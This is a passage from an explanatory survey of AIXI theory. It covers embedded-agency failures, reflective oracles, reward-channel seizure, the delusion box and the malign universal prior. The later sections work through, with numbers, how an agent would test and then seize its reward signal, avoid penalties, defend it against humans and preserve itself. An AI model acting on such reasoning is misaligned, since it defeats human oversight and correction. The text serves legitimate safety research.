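In practice we have to stop slow programs after some number of steps, so the network learns to imitate a version of M with a time limit. Any particular long program is also very rare in such data. A trillion random programs would include a particular 40-bit program about once, and would have about one chance in a million of including a particular 60-bit program. AIXItl has the same limit of around 40 bits on a fast computer. A network might get past this limit by learning parts that many programs share and combining them in new ways, but the argument about average surprise doesn't guarantee that.

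### Whether language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor

Internet text comes from sources that random bits would almost never produce, such as people who know chemistry or write contracts. Genewein and colleagues suggest training an approximate universal predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. They offer this as a remedy for the arbitrary choice of universal machine, because the data would help determine which patterns the predictor expects.

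Large language models learn to predict the next token, or piece of text, in something like this way. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that learning to predict large and varied data amounts to compressing it by finding the procedures that generate it. The connection between prediction and compression is exact because the probability a predictor gives a symbol determines how many bits the symbol takes to store. A symbol given probability ½ takes one bit, and one given probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to reduce its total surprise is therefore the same as training it to shorten the compressed text.

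Kolmogorov complexity, however, also includes the length of the program that restores the data. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reports that large pretrained models compress data very well, but do worse than standard compression software once we count the size of the models. A model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up two gigabytes, so using it to compress a one-gigabyte file would always take more space than the file itself. Making the model smaller doesn't necessarily help, because its predictions get worse. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues trained smaller models on 165 gigabytes of text, images and sound to look for a better balance between size and prediction. They found that small models can do well on several kinds of data at once but, unlike large ones, generally transfer poorly to kinds they have not seen.

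Counting the parameters may be too strict for a comparison with AIXI, which corresponds to an architecture and a training algorithm rather than a finished model. Someone who has the training program can rebuild the model step by step while decompressing the data, so only the program and the compressed data need to be stored. By that measure a large model has a short description, but its poor predictions early in training make the compressed data longer.

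*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proves that there are training objectives for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, whose best solution compresses any dataset optimally up to a constant as the model's resource limits increase. The architecture is therefore not an obstacle in principle. However, the result applies only to the best solution of a specially designed objective, while ordinary training uses a different objective and may not find its best solution.

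*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression doesn't show that a model weighs programs by their length. A standard compressor such as LZW, which replaces repeated strings with references to a dictionary, works best on data with many repetitions. It would barely compress the digits of π, although a short program can print them. A language model may likewise have learned many statistical regularities without coming close to Solomonoff's prior.

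The objection is right about what low surprise can prove, but it doesn't support the title's claim that the models are not estimators of Solomonoff induction at all. The phrase "approximates Solomonoff induction" is also vaguer than both sides suggest because, as Sterkenburg pointed out, every computable predictor approximates M for some universal machine and some time limit. A more useful question is which regularities a model can learn from a given amount of data, and whether larger models learn kinds of regularity that smaller ones miss.

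Genewein and colleagues combine the work on learned predictors with Self-AIXI and AIQI, which show that prediction can do most of what AIXI does. In their view, this gives some theoretical support for pretraining a very large model on varied data and then adding explicit planning to make it an agent. The argument assumes an expressive enough network and good enough training, and they describe it as "neither complete nor conclusive". They leave open how far today's AI agents, which surround a language model with tools and instructions, do the planning that AIXI's definition calls for. They also note that current models still struggle with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

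Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the success this argument explains arguably came mostly from other sources. They mention an AI system that translated a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks, a far more complex task than playing rock-paper-scissors. They also warn that simply giving a brute-force search more computing power fails on nearly every realistic problem, and that the large gains have come from searching more efficiently.

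## What goes wrong when AIXI is part of the world it models

AIXI computes its actions outside its environment, and only actions and percepts pass between the two. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention the usual comparison with a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, an agent separate from his world, with Emmy, who is made of the same pieces as the rest of hers. Emmy can think about herself, but she also faces dangers from within, such as creating a subsystem that works against her goals. AIXI is a good model of Alexei, but any machine we build would be an *embedded agent* like Emmy. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* points out that this includes computable approximations such as AIXItl, which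 would be physical objects that their surroundings could affect.

The AIXI equation reflects the boundary between agent and environment. For each future step, it sums over possible percepts but takes the maximum over actions. It has no term for a damaged machine that outputs something other than the best action.

### The anvil

Suppose an anvil hangs above the computer running AIXI, and AIXI controls an arm that can release the anvil. AIXI will leave the anvil alone only if its programs predict that releasing it would lead to less reward. AIXI's history contains no direct evidence about this, because its computer has never been crushed.

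Suppose the agent earns a reward of 0.5 per step for its usual work and would earn 1 for the step in which it releases the anvil. Two programs fit everything it has seen. The shorter one predicts that percepts will continue as usual after the anvil falls, and the other, which is ten bits longer, predicts that they will stop. AIXI therefore gives destruction a probability of 1 in 1,025. Releasing the anvil adds 0.5 at once and lowers expected reward by 0.5/1,025 for each later step, so AIXI releases it if fewer than 1,025 steps remain after this one. If the second program were 20 bits longer than the first, AIXI would release the anvil with up to about a million steps left.

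Experience could reverse this. If the agent had watched anvils crush other computers and seen their signals stop, a program with one rule for all computers might become the shorter of the two. But before the anvil fell, the agent would also have to work out which of the objects in front of its camera its own percepts depend on.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI can represent its own death in a limited way, because its class of environments includes programs that stop producing percepts, and an agent that receives no percept can't take another action. Because of these programs, the probabilities AIXI's mixture assigns to all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. If the probabilities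 add up to 0.97, the estimate is 3%.

Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that maximises expected reward behaves exactly as if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step. Death therefore has a value of 0 for the agent, although no designer chose that value. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can either die at once or live on with a reward of 0.3 per step. It will live. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living brings −0.7 per step while death still brings 0, so the agent will kill itself. More generally, they proved that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death if rewards are never negative and some action has a value above zero, and seeks it if rewards are always negative.

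AIXI doesn't know its environment, and the longer it lives, the more confident it becomes that it will survive. Suppose it starts out considering two worlds equally likely, a safe one and one that kills it with probability 10% at each step. After it survives 20 steps, the probability it assigns to the dangerous world has fallen to about 11%, and its estimate of the risk at the next step has fallen from 5% to about 1%. If the world is dangerous, the risk is still 10%. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate goes to zero whatever the true risk is.

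This is less alarming than it sounds, because few agents live long enough to become badly overconfident. In the dangerous world, an agent survives 20 steps only about 12% of the time and 100 steps about once in 38,000 attempts. The theorem also applies only to the course of action that AIXI follows. AIXI may still believe that some other action would be fatal or, like the agent with the anvil, that a fatal action is safe.

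It isn't clear that the missing probability represents death. A program can stop producing percepts because it is stuck in a calculation unrelated to any danger to the agent. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the missing probability could instead represent complete ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter, who also wrote that paper, know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

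When rewards are never negative, AIXI's usual calculation fits both readings of the missing probability, as death or as a future about which the agent can't count on anything. Suppose action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If the reward at step n has weight 2⁻ⁿ, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1 under either reading. The two readings can give different results for more general goals, where someone has to decide how much a life that ends early is worth.

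### What an AIXI-like agent could learn about its own body

Nate Soares, then a researcher at MIRI, started a long argument on LessWrong with his post *Failures of an embodied AIXI*. He described two games in which AIXItl, running on a robot inside the game world, does badly no matter how much training it gets.

In the first game, the robot carries cargo worth $1 and a second robot, Omega, carries cargo worth $100. Omega will swap only if it reads the first part of the robot's program and finds simple code there that is certain to hand over the cargo. AIXItl controls the robot's movements but not the contents of its program, so it can never satisfy Omega. In the second game, both players get 2 if they cooperate. The robot could get 3 by exploiting Omega, but working out how takes a lot of computation, which gives off heat. If Omega detects the heat, it defects, and both get 1. AIXItl runs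 a vast number of programs before every move, so it always gives off heat and gets 1.

Several commenters blamed the way AIXItl was connected to the robot. One proposed treating each output of AIXItl as a complete new program for the robot, running that program, and then restoring AIXItl from a backup. AIXItl could then rewrite the robot's code, but it would have no control over the backup and still wouldn't understand that it might die. Another objected that people can't reprogram their brains at will or stop them from giving off heat either. Soares replied that an ideal agent should still be able to win the second game, and that he was trying to show that AIXItl is no longer superior to every program with the same limits once it is part of the world. He seems right about that, because although a better connection to the robot can fix AIXItl's problem in the first game, in the second it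 would have to do its enormous search before it could decide to stop computing.

The commenters disagreed more sharply about what such an agent could learn. One argued that an AIXI with a camera and a mirror could learn nearly everything about its body, because its camera, motors and wires all obey computable physics. It could predict, for example, that its decisions would have no effect once its motors were destroyed. Both sides expected it to use this knowledge to interfere with its reward signal.

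Soares replied that the agent might notice that its memory matched its calculations, but would not believe that changing the memory could change the calculations. He thought it wouldn't pay a penny to protect its code from a cosmic ray. The commenter eventually recognized that, however accurately a program simulates the robot in his example, the simulated machine never determines what AIXI does next, because the program takes each action as an input from outside.

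A third participant pointed out that AIXI's class does include programs that obey its actions up to some step, then ignore them and take instructions from another part of the world, a "successor". The agent can influence what happens after that step only by changing the successor beforehand. If a cosmic ray left the robot repeating one movement for ever, for example, a short program could describe the result. If AIXI gave such programs enough weight, it would protect its hardware, so the remark about the penny overstates the case.

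Two difficulties remain. The successor in such a program has to be computable, so it can't be AIXI itself. These programs also need enough weight before the first accident, when the agent has no evidence favouring them over simpler ones. The participant who proposed them accepted that this was hard, and suggested giving the agent a self-preservation instinct or a guardian to protect it while it learned. Both sides also agreed that no agent, including AIXI, can do well in every environment where mistakes are irreversible.

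### A world that contains the hypercomputer

AIXItl is an ordinary program, but AIXI needs a hypercomputer. If that hypercomputer is part of the world, the world as a whole is not computable. AIXI considers only computable environments, so no program it considers describes the whole world correctly.

AIXI can sometimes model a world that its own uncomputable actions affect, because its programs take those actions as input and only have to predict the percepts. In a world that returns each action as the next percept, for example, AIXI's actions may form an uncomputable sequence, but a very short program describes the world perfectly, and AIXI will soon rely on it.

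Problems arise when the hypercomputer running AIXI affects its percepts by some route other than its actions. The hypercomputer's cooling fan might speed up during certain calculations, or somebody in the same laboratory might use the machine and read out the answers. The true environment may then be outside the class of environments AIXI considers. If so, it has no weight in AIXI's mixture, ξ. Solomonoff's error bound and the convergence of AIXI's expected reward to its true value then no longer hold, because both depend on that weight. AIXI would still maximise expected reward under ξ, even if ξ described the world badly.

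The mixture's total surprise still exceeds that of any n-bit program by at most n bits, because this bound holds for every sequence. AIXI can therefore predict an uncomputable world about as well as the best short program can, which is sometimes very well.

Suppose the person in the laboratory reads out, in order, whether each of the first million programs ever stops. No program can produce the infinite list of such answers. But a program given the number of these million that stop can run them all in parallel until that many have stopped, then report that the rest never will. It needs about 20 bits for that number, about 20 more to specify the million, and a constant number of bits for the procedure. The mixture's total surprisal over the million answers is therefore at most about 40 bits plus a constant, so it must predict nearly all of them well. This argument does not cover a rival who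 uses the hypercomputer to defy AIXI's predictions.

Enlarging the class lets AIXI model hypercomputers weaker than its own, but never the one it runs on. If the class includes every program that can consult a halting oracle, AIXI can describe a world that contains halting oracles and the colleague who reads out the answers. But to plan with this larger class, the agent needs a second-level oracle, and a world containing one is again outside the class. Each further enlargement leads to the same problem one level higher.

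### Other agents and the grain of truth

A second AIXI causes the same difficulty as the hypercomputer. Each of the two is uncomputable, so neither is among the other's hypotheses.

Game theorists know a general form of this problem. A player in a game has a grain of truth, which AIQI's guarantee requires, if it gives positive probability to what the other players will actually do. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if all players in an endlessly repeated game have a grain of truth and respond optimally to their beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

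*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a small example. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better still by defecting. Suppose each player considers only policies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect for ever. The best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect first. That policy is also in the class, so the players have a grain of truth, meaning that each considers the policy the other actually follows. If we add the policy "copy the other player's last move", the best response is no longer in the class. This is typical, because an agent that reasons about a class of policies usually has to be more powerful than any policy in the class.

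### Reflective oracles

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine two players with unlimited computing power who know each other's source code. If the first player is going to choose heads and the second can predict it, the second will choose tails. But if the first can predict that, it will choose tails as well. Simulating the opponent doesn't help, because each simulation would have to simulate the other player, without end. A halting oracle doesn't help either, because a machine with one can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other machines that also have one.

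Their solution is the reflective oracle, which AIQI's guarantee also relies on. Given a number p and a program that may itself consult the oracle, it answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, the oracle can give either answer, and it sometimes chooses at random, with any probabilities.

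A program could ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the right answer would be no. If the oracle answered yes 70% of the time, the program would output 1 only 30% of the time, so the oracle would have to answer no every time. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, which is the only case where the rule allows a random answer.

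Matching pennies works in the same way. Each player asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of heads − value of tails + 1)/2,

and chooses heads if the oracle answers that this is more than ½. Suppose the second player chose heads 60% of the time. Heads would then be worth 0.6 to the first player and tails 0.4, so the program would output 1 with probability 0.6, and the oracle would have to tell the first player to choose heads every time. The second player would then have to choose tails every time, which contradicts the 60%. The only consistent solution is for both to choose heads with probability ½, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

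Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads to it. If a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play. The agents have to share the oracle, and the laws of their world have to be computable with its help.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used these oracles to define a reflective AIXI, which considers every environment that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. Leike and colleagues proved that a program with the same oracle can compute both its mixture and an optimal policy. The agent therefore needs no stronger oracle than the environments it considers, and those environments can contain other agents like it. This also removes one objection from the forum debate, because a successor can run the same algorithm as the agent.

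An ordinary program can also approximate a reflective oracle. It looks for consistent answers to the first question, then to the first two, and so on, with ever finer probabilities. When it can't extend its answers consistently, it goes back and revises earlier ones. It returns to each stage only finitely often, so its answers converge, which makes the oracle limit computable. The oracle can't serve as a halting oracle, because its random answers hide too much information. Exact ties between actions, which make AIXI's choice hard to compute, cause no problem here because the oracle may answer either way. Wyeth and Hutter note that limit computability is a better result than anyone has shown for exact AIXI. The original construction was for binary outputs, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* extends it to any finite set of symbols.

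A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play if the agents also have to learn what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two reflective agents with dogmatic priors that play matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always chooses heads. The second wins a third of the rounds and could win them all by countering the pattern, but it never tries because, under its prior, doing anything else would probably lead to ruin. With Thompson sampling, the agents explore enough to avoid this. In any environment that is computable with the oracle, the probability that each agent is playing within ε of its best response goes to one.

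### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI still treats its own next action as an input from outside. A more direct way to remove the boundary between agent and environment is to let one program generate the entire history, including the actions. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent that does this, which they call *joint AIXI*. It applies Solomonoff's predictor to the combined sequence of actions and percepts, and uses the predictions to plan.

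Joint AIXI can fail even in a very simple world that returns each action as the next percept. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct percept never settles at 100%. The guarantee about total surprise still holds, but it covers actions and percepts together, so good predictions of the actions can offset bad predictions of the percepts. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem because it doesn't predict its own actions.

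The failure may not matter much in practice. Wyeth and Hutter assume an adversary chooses the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose those actions itself. They also proved that if we rescale the predictor's probabilities to add up to one, it learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Whether joint AIXI acts well in reasonable environments is an open question.

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google combine self-prediction with reflective oracles in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each hypothesis their agents consider covers a whole universe, including the agent and its surroundings. The reflective oracle ensures that the true universe is among the hypotheses, so the agent's predictions of its own actions and percepts converge to the right probabilities.

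Because one program produces both an agent's actions and the rest of the world, each action is evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the two choices as independent will defect, since that scores more whatever the other does. But an agent that expects the other to make the same choice with probability q expects 3q points from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

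The preference for short programs makes similarity between agents more plausible from the start. If describing an agent takes 1,000 bits, a universe with two unrelated agents needs about 2,000 bits, while a universe with two copies might need only 1,020. The copy therefore starts with 2⁹⁸⁰ times the weight of any particular unrelated agent with a 1,000-bit description. All the other possible agents together may still outweigh the copy, but observing similar behaviour can quickly change that.

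Philosophers have long disagreed about whether cooperating with a copy of oneself is rational. *Causal decision theory* counts only what an action causes, and one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues side with *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Their main convergence theorem shows that the agents approach a state in which each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. The theorem doesn't settle the dispute, and an agent's beliefs about what would follow an action it never takes could still be wrong.

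These agents all have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this the serious limitation of reflective AIXI, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) had gone further and defined a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment computes, within its own limits of time and space, and can modify. In the most extreme version, the agent is just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but they doubt a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

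## Why AIXI would seize its reward signal, and how its prior could mislead it

People could try to teach AIXI to put an apricot on a plate by pressing a button that sends it a reward of 1 whenever they see an apricot there. They care about the apricot, but AIXI's equation contains only the rewards, so AIXI maximises the reward it receives. Arbital's *Environmental goals* lists several other ways to get that reward. The agent could make fake apricots that fool the person watching, take over the button, change the button's signal, or take over the incoming signal directly.

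AIXI does its calculations outside its world, but the person, the button and the wires are inside that world, where AIXI's actions can affect them. They form the reward channel, the physical route by which the reward number reaches the agent. Always pressing the button at the right moment wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent could still take the button.

### Two explanations for the same rewards

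Cohen, Hutter (who invented AIXI) and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards would probably interfere with them. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for a general audience in The Conversation article *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records.

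Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number that reached the camera, so two hypotheses fit all the agent's data. On the box hypothesis, future rewards will match the number on the box, as the designers intended. On the camera hypothesis, they will match whatever number reaches the camera. The agent can test these hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the paper, which would refute the box hypothesis, and the agent would from then on try to control what reaches the camera.

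The argument makes six assumptions, and AIXI satisfies two of them by definition. One is that the agent can think of the camera hypothesis, which AIXI can do because its mixture contains every computable environment. The other is that the agent can recognise when information is worth giving up some reward to get, which is part of AIXI's planning calculation.

Another assumption, which is not always true, is that the agent has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis. Suppose an agent has only seen a chessboard and received rewards for winning. A program that models the world as a chessboard where winning brings reward is far shorter than one that describes the Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess, and the memory cell that holds the result. An agent that works in the wider world needs a model of that world anyway, so describing the camera or the memory cell adds much less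 to the program's length.

The test must also be possible and require little sacrifice, as it does with the piece of paper. Finally, lasting control of the reward must be physically achievable, and the agent must be able to beat the people who try to stop it. Cohen and colleagues assume that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything we can't find a theoretical reason to rule out.

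### When seizing the channel is worth the risk

Suppose honest work pays 0.7 per step. Seizing the channel pays 1 per step if the camera hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. The agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.2, and a single step after the seizure reveals whether it is true. If n steps remain, honest work brings a total of 0.7n. If the agent can go back to work after a failed attempt, trying to seize the channel brings

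0.2 × n + 0.8 × 0.7 × (n − 1) = 0.76n − 0.56.

This is more than 0.7n when n is above 9.33, so the attempt is worthwhile when at least ten steps remain. With ten steps left, the agent expects a reward of 7.04 from trying and 7 from working. It tries even though it thinks the attempt will probably fail, because failure loses one step's reward and success raises its reward for the rest of its life.

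If the agent loses all later reward when an attempt fails, its expected reward from trying is only 0.2n. That is less than 0.7n however long it has left, so it never tries. It would try only if its probability of success were above 0.7.

A penalty of fixed length does not deter the agent when enough steps remain. If the designers withhold all reward for 1,000 steps after a failed attempt, the agent should still try when at least 9,343 steps remain. Even a permanent penalty may not deter an agent that can run a harmless test first. Suppose that covering the camera with paper forfeits one step's reward, brings no punishment and reveals which hypothesis is true. With n steps remaining, the agent expects a total reward of 0.76(n − 1) from testing first, which is more than it expects from honest work when n is at least 13. It avoids the permanent penalty because it seizes the reward channel only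 after learning that this will work.

The penalty for seizing the reward channel therefore matters less than whether the agent can find a safer experiment. Designers would have to rule out every such experiment, including those they haven't thought of.

As with other exploration, program lengths affect how many more steps the agent must expect to live for trying to seize its reward signal to be worthwhile. If the program for the camera hypothesis is ten bits longer than the one for the box hypothesis, and the agent can return to work after failing, it needs about 2,400 remaining steps. If the difference is 1,000 bits, the agent would in practice never try.

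An agent that knows the camera hypothesis is true won't necessarily act on it. If people would detect some attempts and permanently switch off all reward, the agent should go ahead only if its chance of success is above 0.7, or above 0.99 if it earns 0.99 from honest work. The assumptions about physical possibility and about beating people matter here, and no calculation within AIXI's formalism can establish them.

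### Why the agent would defend the channel

An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps with its final goal. Once the agent controls the reward channel and receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, it can increase its expected total only by making an interruption less likely. Suppose a million steps remain. If the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control at each step, it expects a total reward of about 1,000. Reducing the risk to 1 in a million raises this to about 632,000, and reducing it to 1 in ten million raises it to about 952,000.

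According to The Conversation, the agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. It has no other use for the energy, so even a tiny reduction in risk is worth having. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, even without any hostility towards them.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes the same incentive: an agent that could take over and neutralise all threats could then set its own reward for the rest of its life. The published paper concludes that AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" prevents people from making it solve arbitrary tasks.

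But fighting people is also risky. In the example with a risk of 1 in a million per step, the agent already expects a total reward of 632,000. If a successful attack would remove all further risk and a failed one would end the agent's control, attacking is worthwhile only when the probability of success is above 0.632. An agent much weaker than its opponents would do better to leave them alone. The prediction of catastrophe therefore applies only to agents strong enough to expect to win, as Cohen and colleagues specify.

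The anvil example in the previous section showed that AIXI may not understand what would happen if its own computer were destroyed. It can learn about its camera more easily, because it can cover the camera for one step, see what happens to the reward, and continue. AIXI might therefore guard its camera carefully and still drop an anvil on that computer.

### The delusion box

*Delusion Box* notes that Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau (2011) made the idea precise in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They put a device called a *delusion box* between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step, one part of the agent's action acts on the world as usual, and the other is a program that the box applies to the incoming percept before the agent receives it. At first the box passes everything on unchanged,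 but the agent can program it to deliver any percept.

Ring and Orseau considered four agents that plan in the same way but have different goals.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box to deceive itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its percepts | Yes, by setting the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Early achievement of a goal defined by its observations | Yes, by displaying the observations that count as success |
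| Prediction-seeking | The number of percepts it predicts correctly | Yes, by producing an easily predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments it can rule out | Not consistently |

AIXI is a reward-seeking agent of this kind. Ring and Orseau calculated how confident it must be that the box exists before it is certain to use it. Let P be the probability of a box and r the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth at least P, since the reward is 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if we suppose that honest work pays the full 1 whenever there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

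P > 1/(2 − r).

For r = 0.7, this bound is about 0.77. The agent in the earlier example tries at a probability of only 0.2 because it can return to work if it is wrong, whereas the bound does not include the value of returning.

The goal-seeking agent may use the box even if it assigns the box a low probability, P. Each step of delay halves the goal's value. Suppose achieving the goal honestly takes ten steps, but three observations would look like success. The box is then worth at least P/8 and achieving the goal honestly at most 1/1,024, so the agent uses the box if P is above 1/128. So basing the goal on observations other than reward doesn't prevent this if the agent can fake the observations.

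The knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing about the outside world from percepts it wrote itself, so it has a reason to leave the delusion box alone. Ring and Orseau argue this only for an agent that already knows its environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present their results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems.

Of the three agents that deceive themselves, only the reward-seeking agent can still see the rest of the world, because it needs to replace just its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a drug user who keeps all their ability to reason and to see what is happening.

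They then let the environment read and change the agent's program, which runs on an infinitely fast device outside the environment. In a simple case, the environment can replace the program only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to deliver 0. An agent that knows this gets a reward of 1 exactly as long as its original program survives. It therefore maximises reward by preserving its program, and behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. This result assumes that the agent fully knows its environment. AIXI would first have to learn the same facts, with all the difficulties described in the previous section.

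### Whether trained systems pursue reward

A common objection is that most systems that learn from rewards don't seem to want them. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that we should expect this from training methods that strengthen whatever in a neural network led to a reward. For example, rewarding a robot for putting trash in a bin strengthens the parts of its network used to recognise trash, pick it up and carry it. The robot may never represent the reward itself.

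Turner also points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their main goal. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that regularly accompanies it, such as clean floors. A robot that cares about clean floors might even avoid the reward button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about something else.

This is a good objection to the claim that reinforcement learning must by definition produce agents that pursue reward, but it is weaker as a prediction about particular systems. An agent that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another can do well only by working out what raises the score, so training on such tasks may favour agents that look for the source of reward. Turner added in 2025 that he had not accounted for language models, which have read about rewards before this kind of training begins.

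None of this applies to AIXI, because its equation selects each action directly for its expected reward. No training process strengthens some of its habits, and its reward isn't a tool for shaping a goal that might turn out differently. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. AIXI meets that definition, and Turner himself calls it "explicitly a reward-maximizer" that would kill its makers and then keep control of its reward forever, unless the reward was something like a constant.

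Turner disputes the argument's relevance, since he knows of no real training method that approaches AIXI as it improves. His doubt seems fair for policies in trained networks, but it has less force against programs that explicitly search for the highest predicted reward, as MC-AIXI-CTW does. Such programs share AIXI's goal, although MC-AIXI-CTW's model looks back only a few dozen bits, which is far too simple for the program to discover a reward button.

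### How reasoners inside the prior could bias it

AIXI could seize its reward channel even if its beliefs were perfectly accurate. A separate argument is that someone else might gain control of its beliefs. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a 2024 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, traces this argument to a 2016 blog post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argued that the universal prior may be *malign* because some of the short programs in it could contain intelligent beings who notice that others rely on the programs' output and bias it for their own purposes.

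*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case where this might matter. Someone goes into a sealed room to think for a year and will then write down their conclusions. Other people ask a Solomonoff predictor what those conclusions will be and base an important decision on the answer.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains how predictions from the Solomonoff prior could go wrong. Many programs predict what a person will write. One simulates the person and the room. Another simulates our whole universe from the beginning and includes instructions for finding the person in it. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have simulated ours and broadcast what the person writes.

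The last of these could have a short program, even though it sounds absurdly complicated. Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules. He estimates about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that eventually leads to intelligent life, and 2 for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals. Allowing for error, he puts the total between 10 and 1,000 bytes. These are guesses, and nobody has found such a starting pattern.

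If intelligent beings evolved in that universe, they could discover that its physics is simple and infer that predictors in other universes include a program for theirs. They could then look for places where a short program would be likely to read its output, and take control of them. We could do the same in principle. Some program simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could write any message we liked into that program's output by moving iron.

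The beings would next choose whom to influence. A commenter on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* suggests that they could simulate many civilisations, find cases where someone uses Solomonoff's method, and give more attention to those where a biased answer would be most valuable. They would broadcast correct predictions while this increased their program's weight, then send the answer that suited them when the important decision came.

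Their influence would depend on program lengths. Suppose an honest program for the person's writing takes 1,000 bits and the program for the beings' universe takes 990. Both have predicted everything correctly so far, so the beings' program has 1,024 times the weight of the honest one and almost completely determines the next prediction. If the beings' program were ten bits longer than the honest one, it would have about 0.1% of the weight. With values between 0 and 1, the beings could change AIXI's estimate of any action's value by at most about 0.001, which would affect its choice only when the best actions have nearly equal values.

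Xu argues that the beings' program might be shorter because an honest program has to specify one particular stream of data among everything in our universe, which could take many bits. The beings can find that stream by asking which predictions are worth influencing. Xu guesses that only one universe in a million to a billion uses a universal machine that suits them, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring the other cases, they gain a factor of a billion to a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits.

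### Why unlimited computing power makes this worse

Because the universal prior ignores running time, a program can simulate billions of years of evolution, and then a civilisation that simulates other universes, without losing any prior weight. A large number of steps can even take fewer bits to specify than a small one, because 10¹⁰⁰ has a shorter description than a smaller number with no regular pattern.

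Xu illustrates the danger with an imaginary programming language in which every character of a command must appear ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to write one command that passes ordinary text to a normal Python interpreter, and then write the rest in Python. Any safety features of the outer language would be lost, because nearly all the computation would happen in Python. A simple universe full of intelligent beings could play the role of Python for the universal prior.

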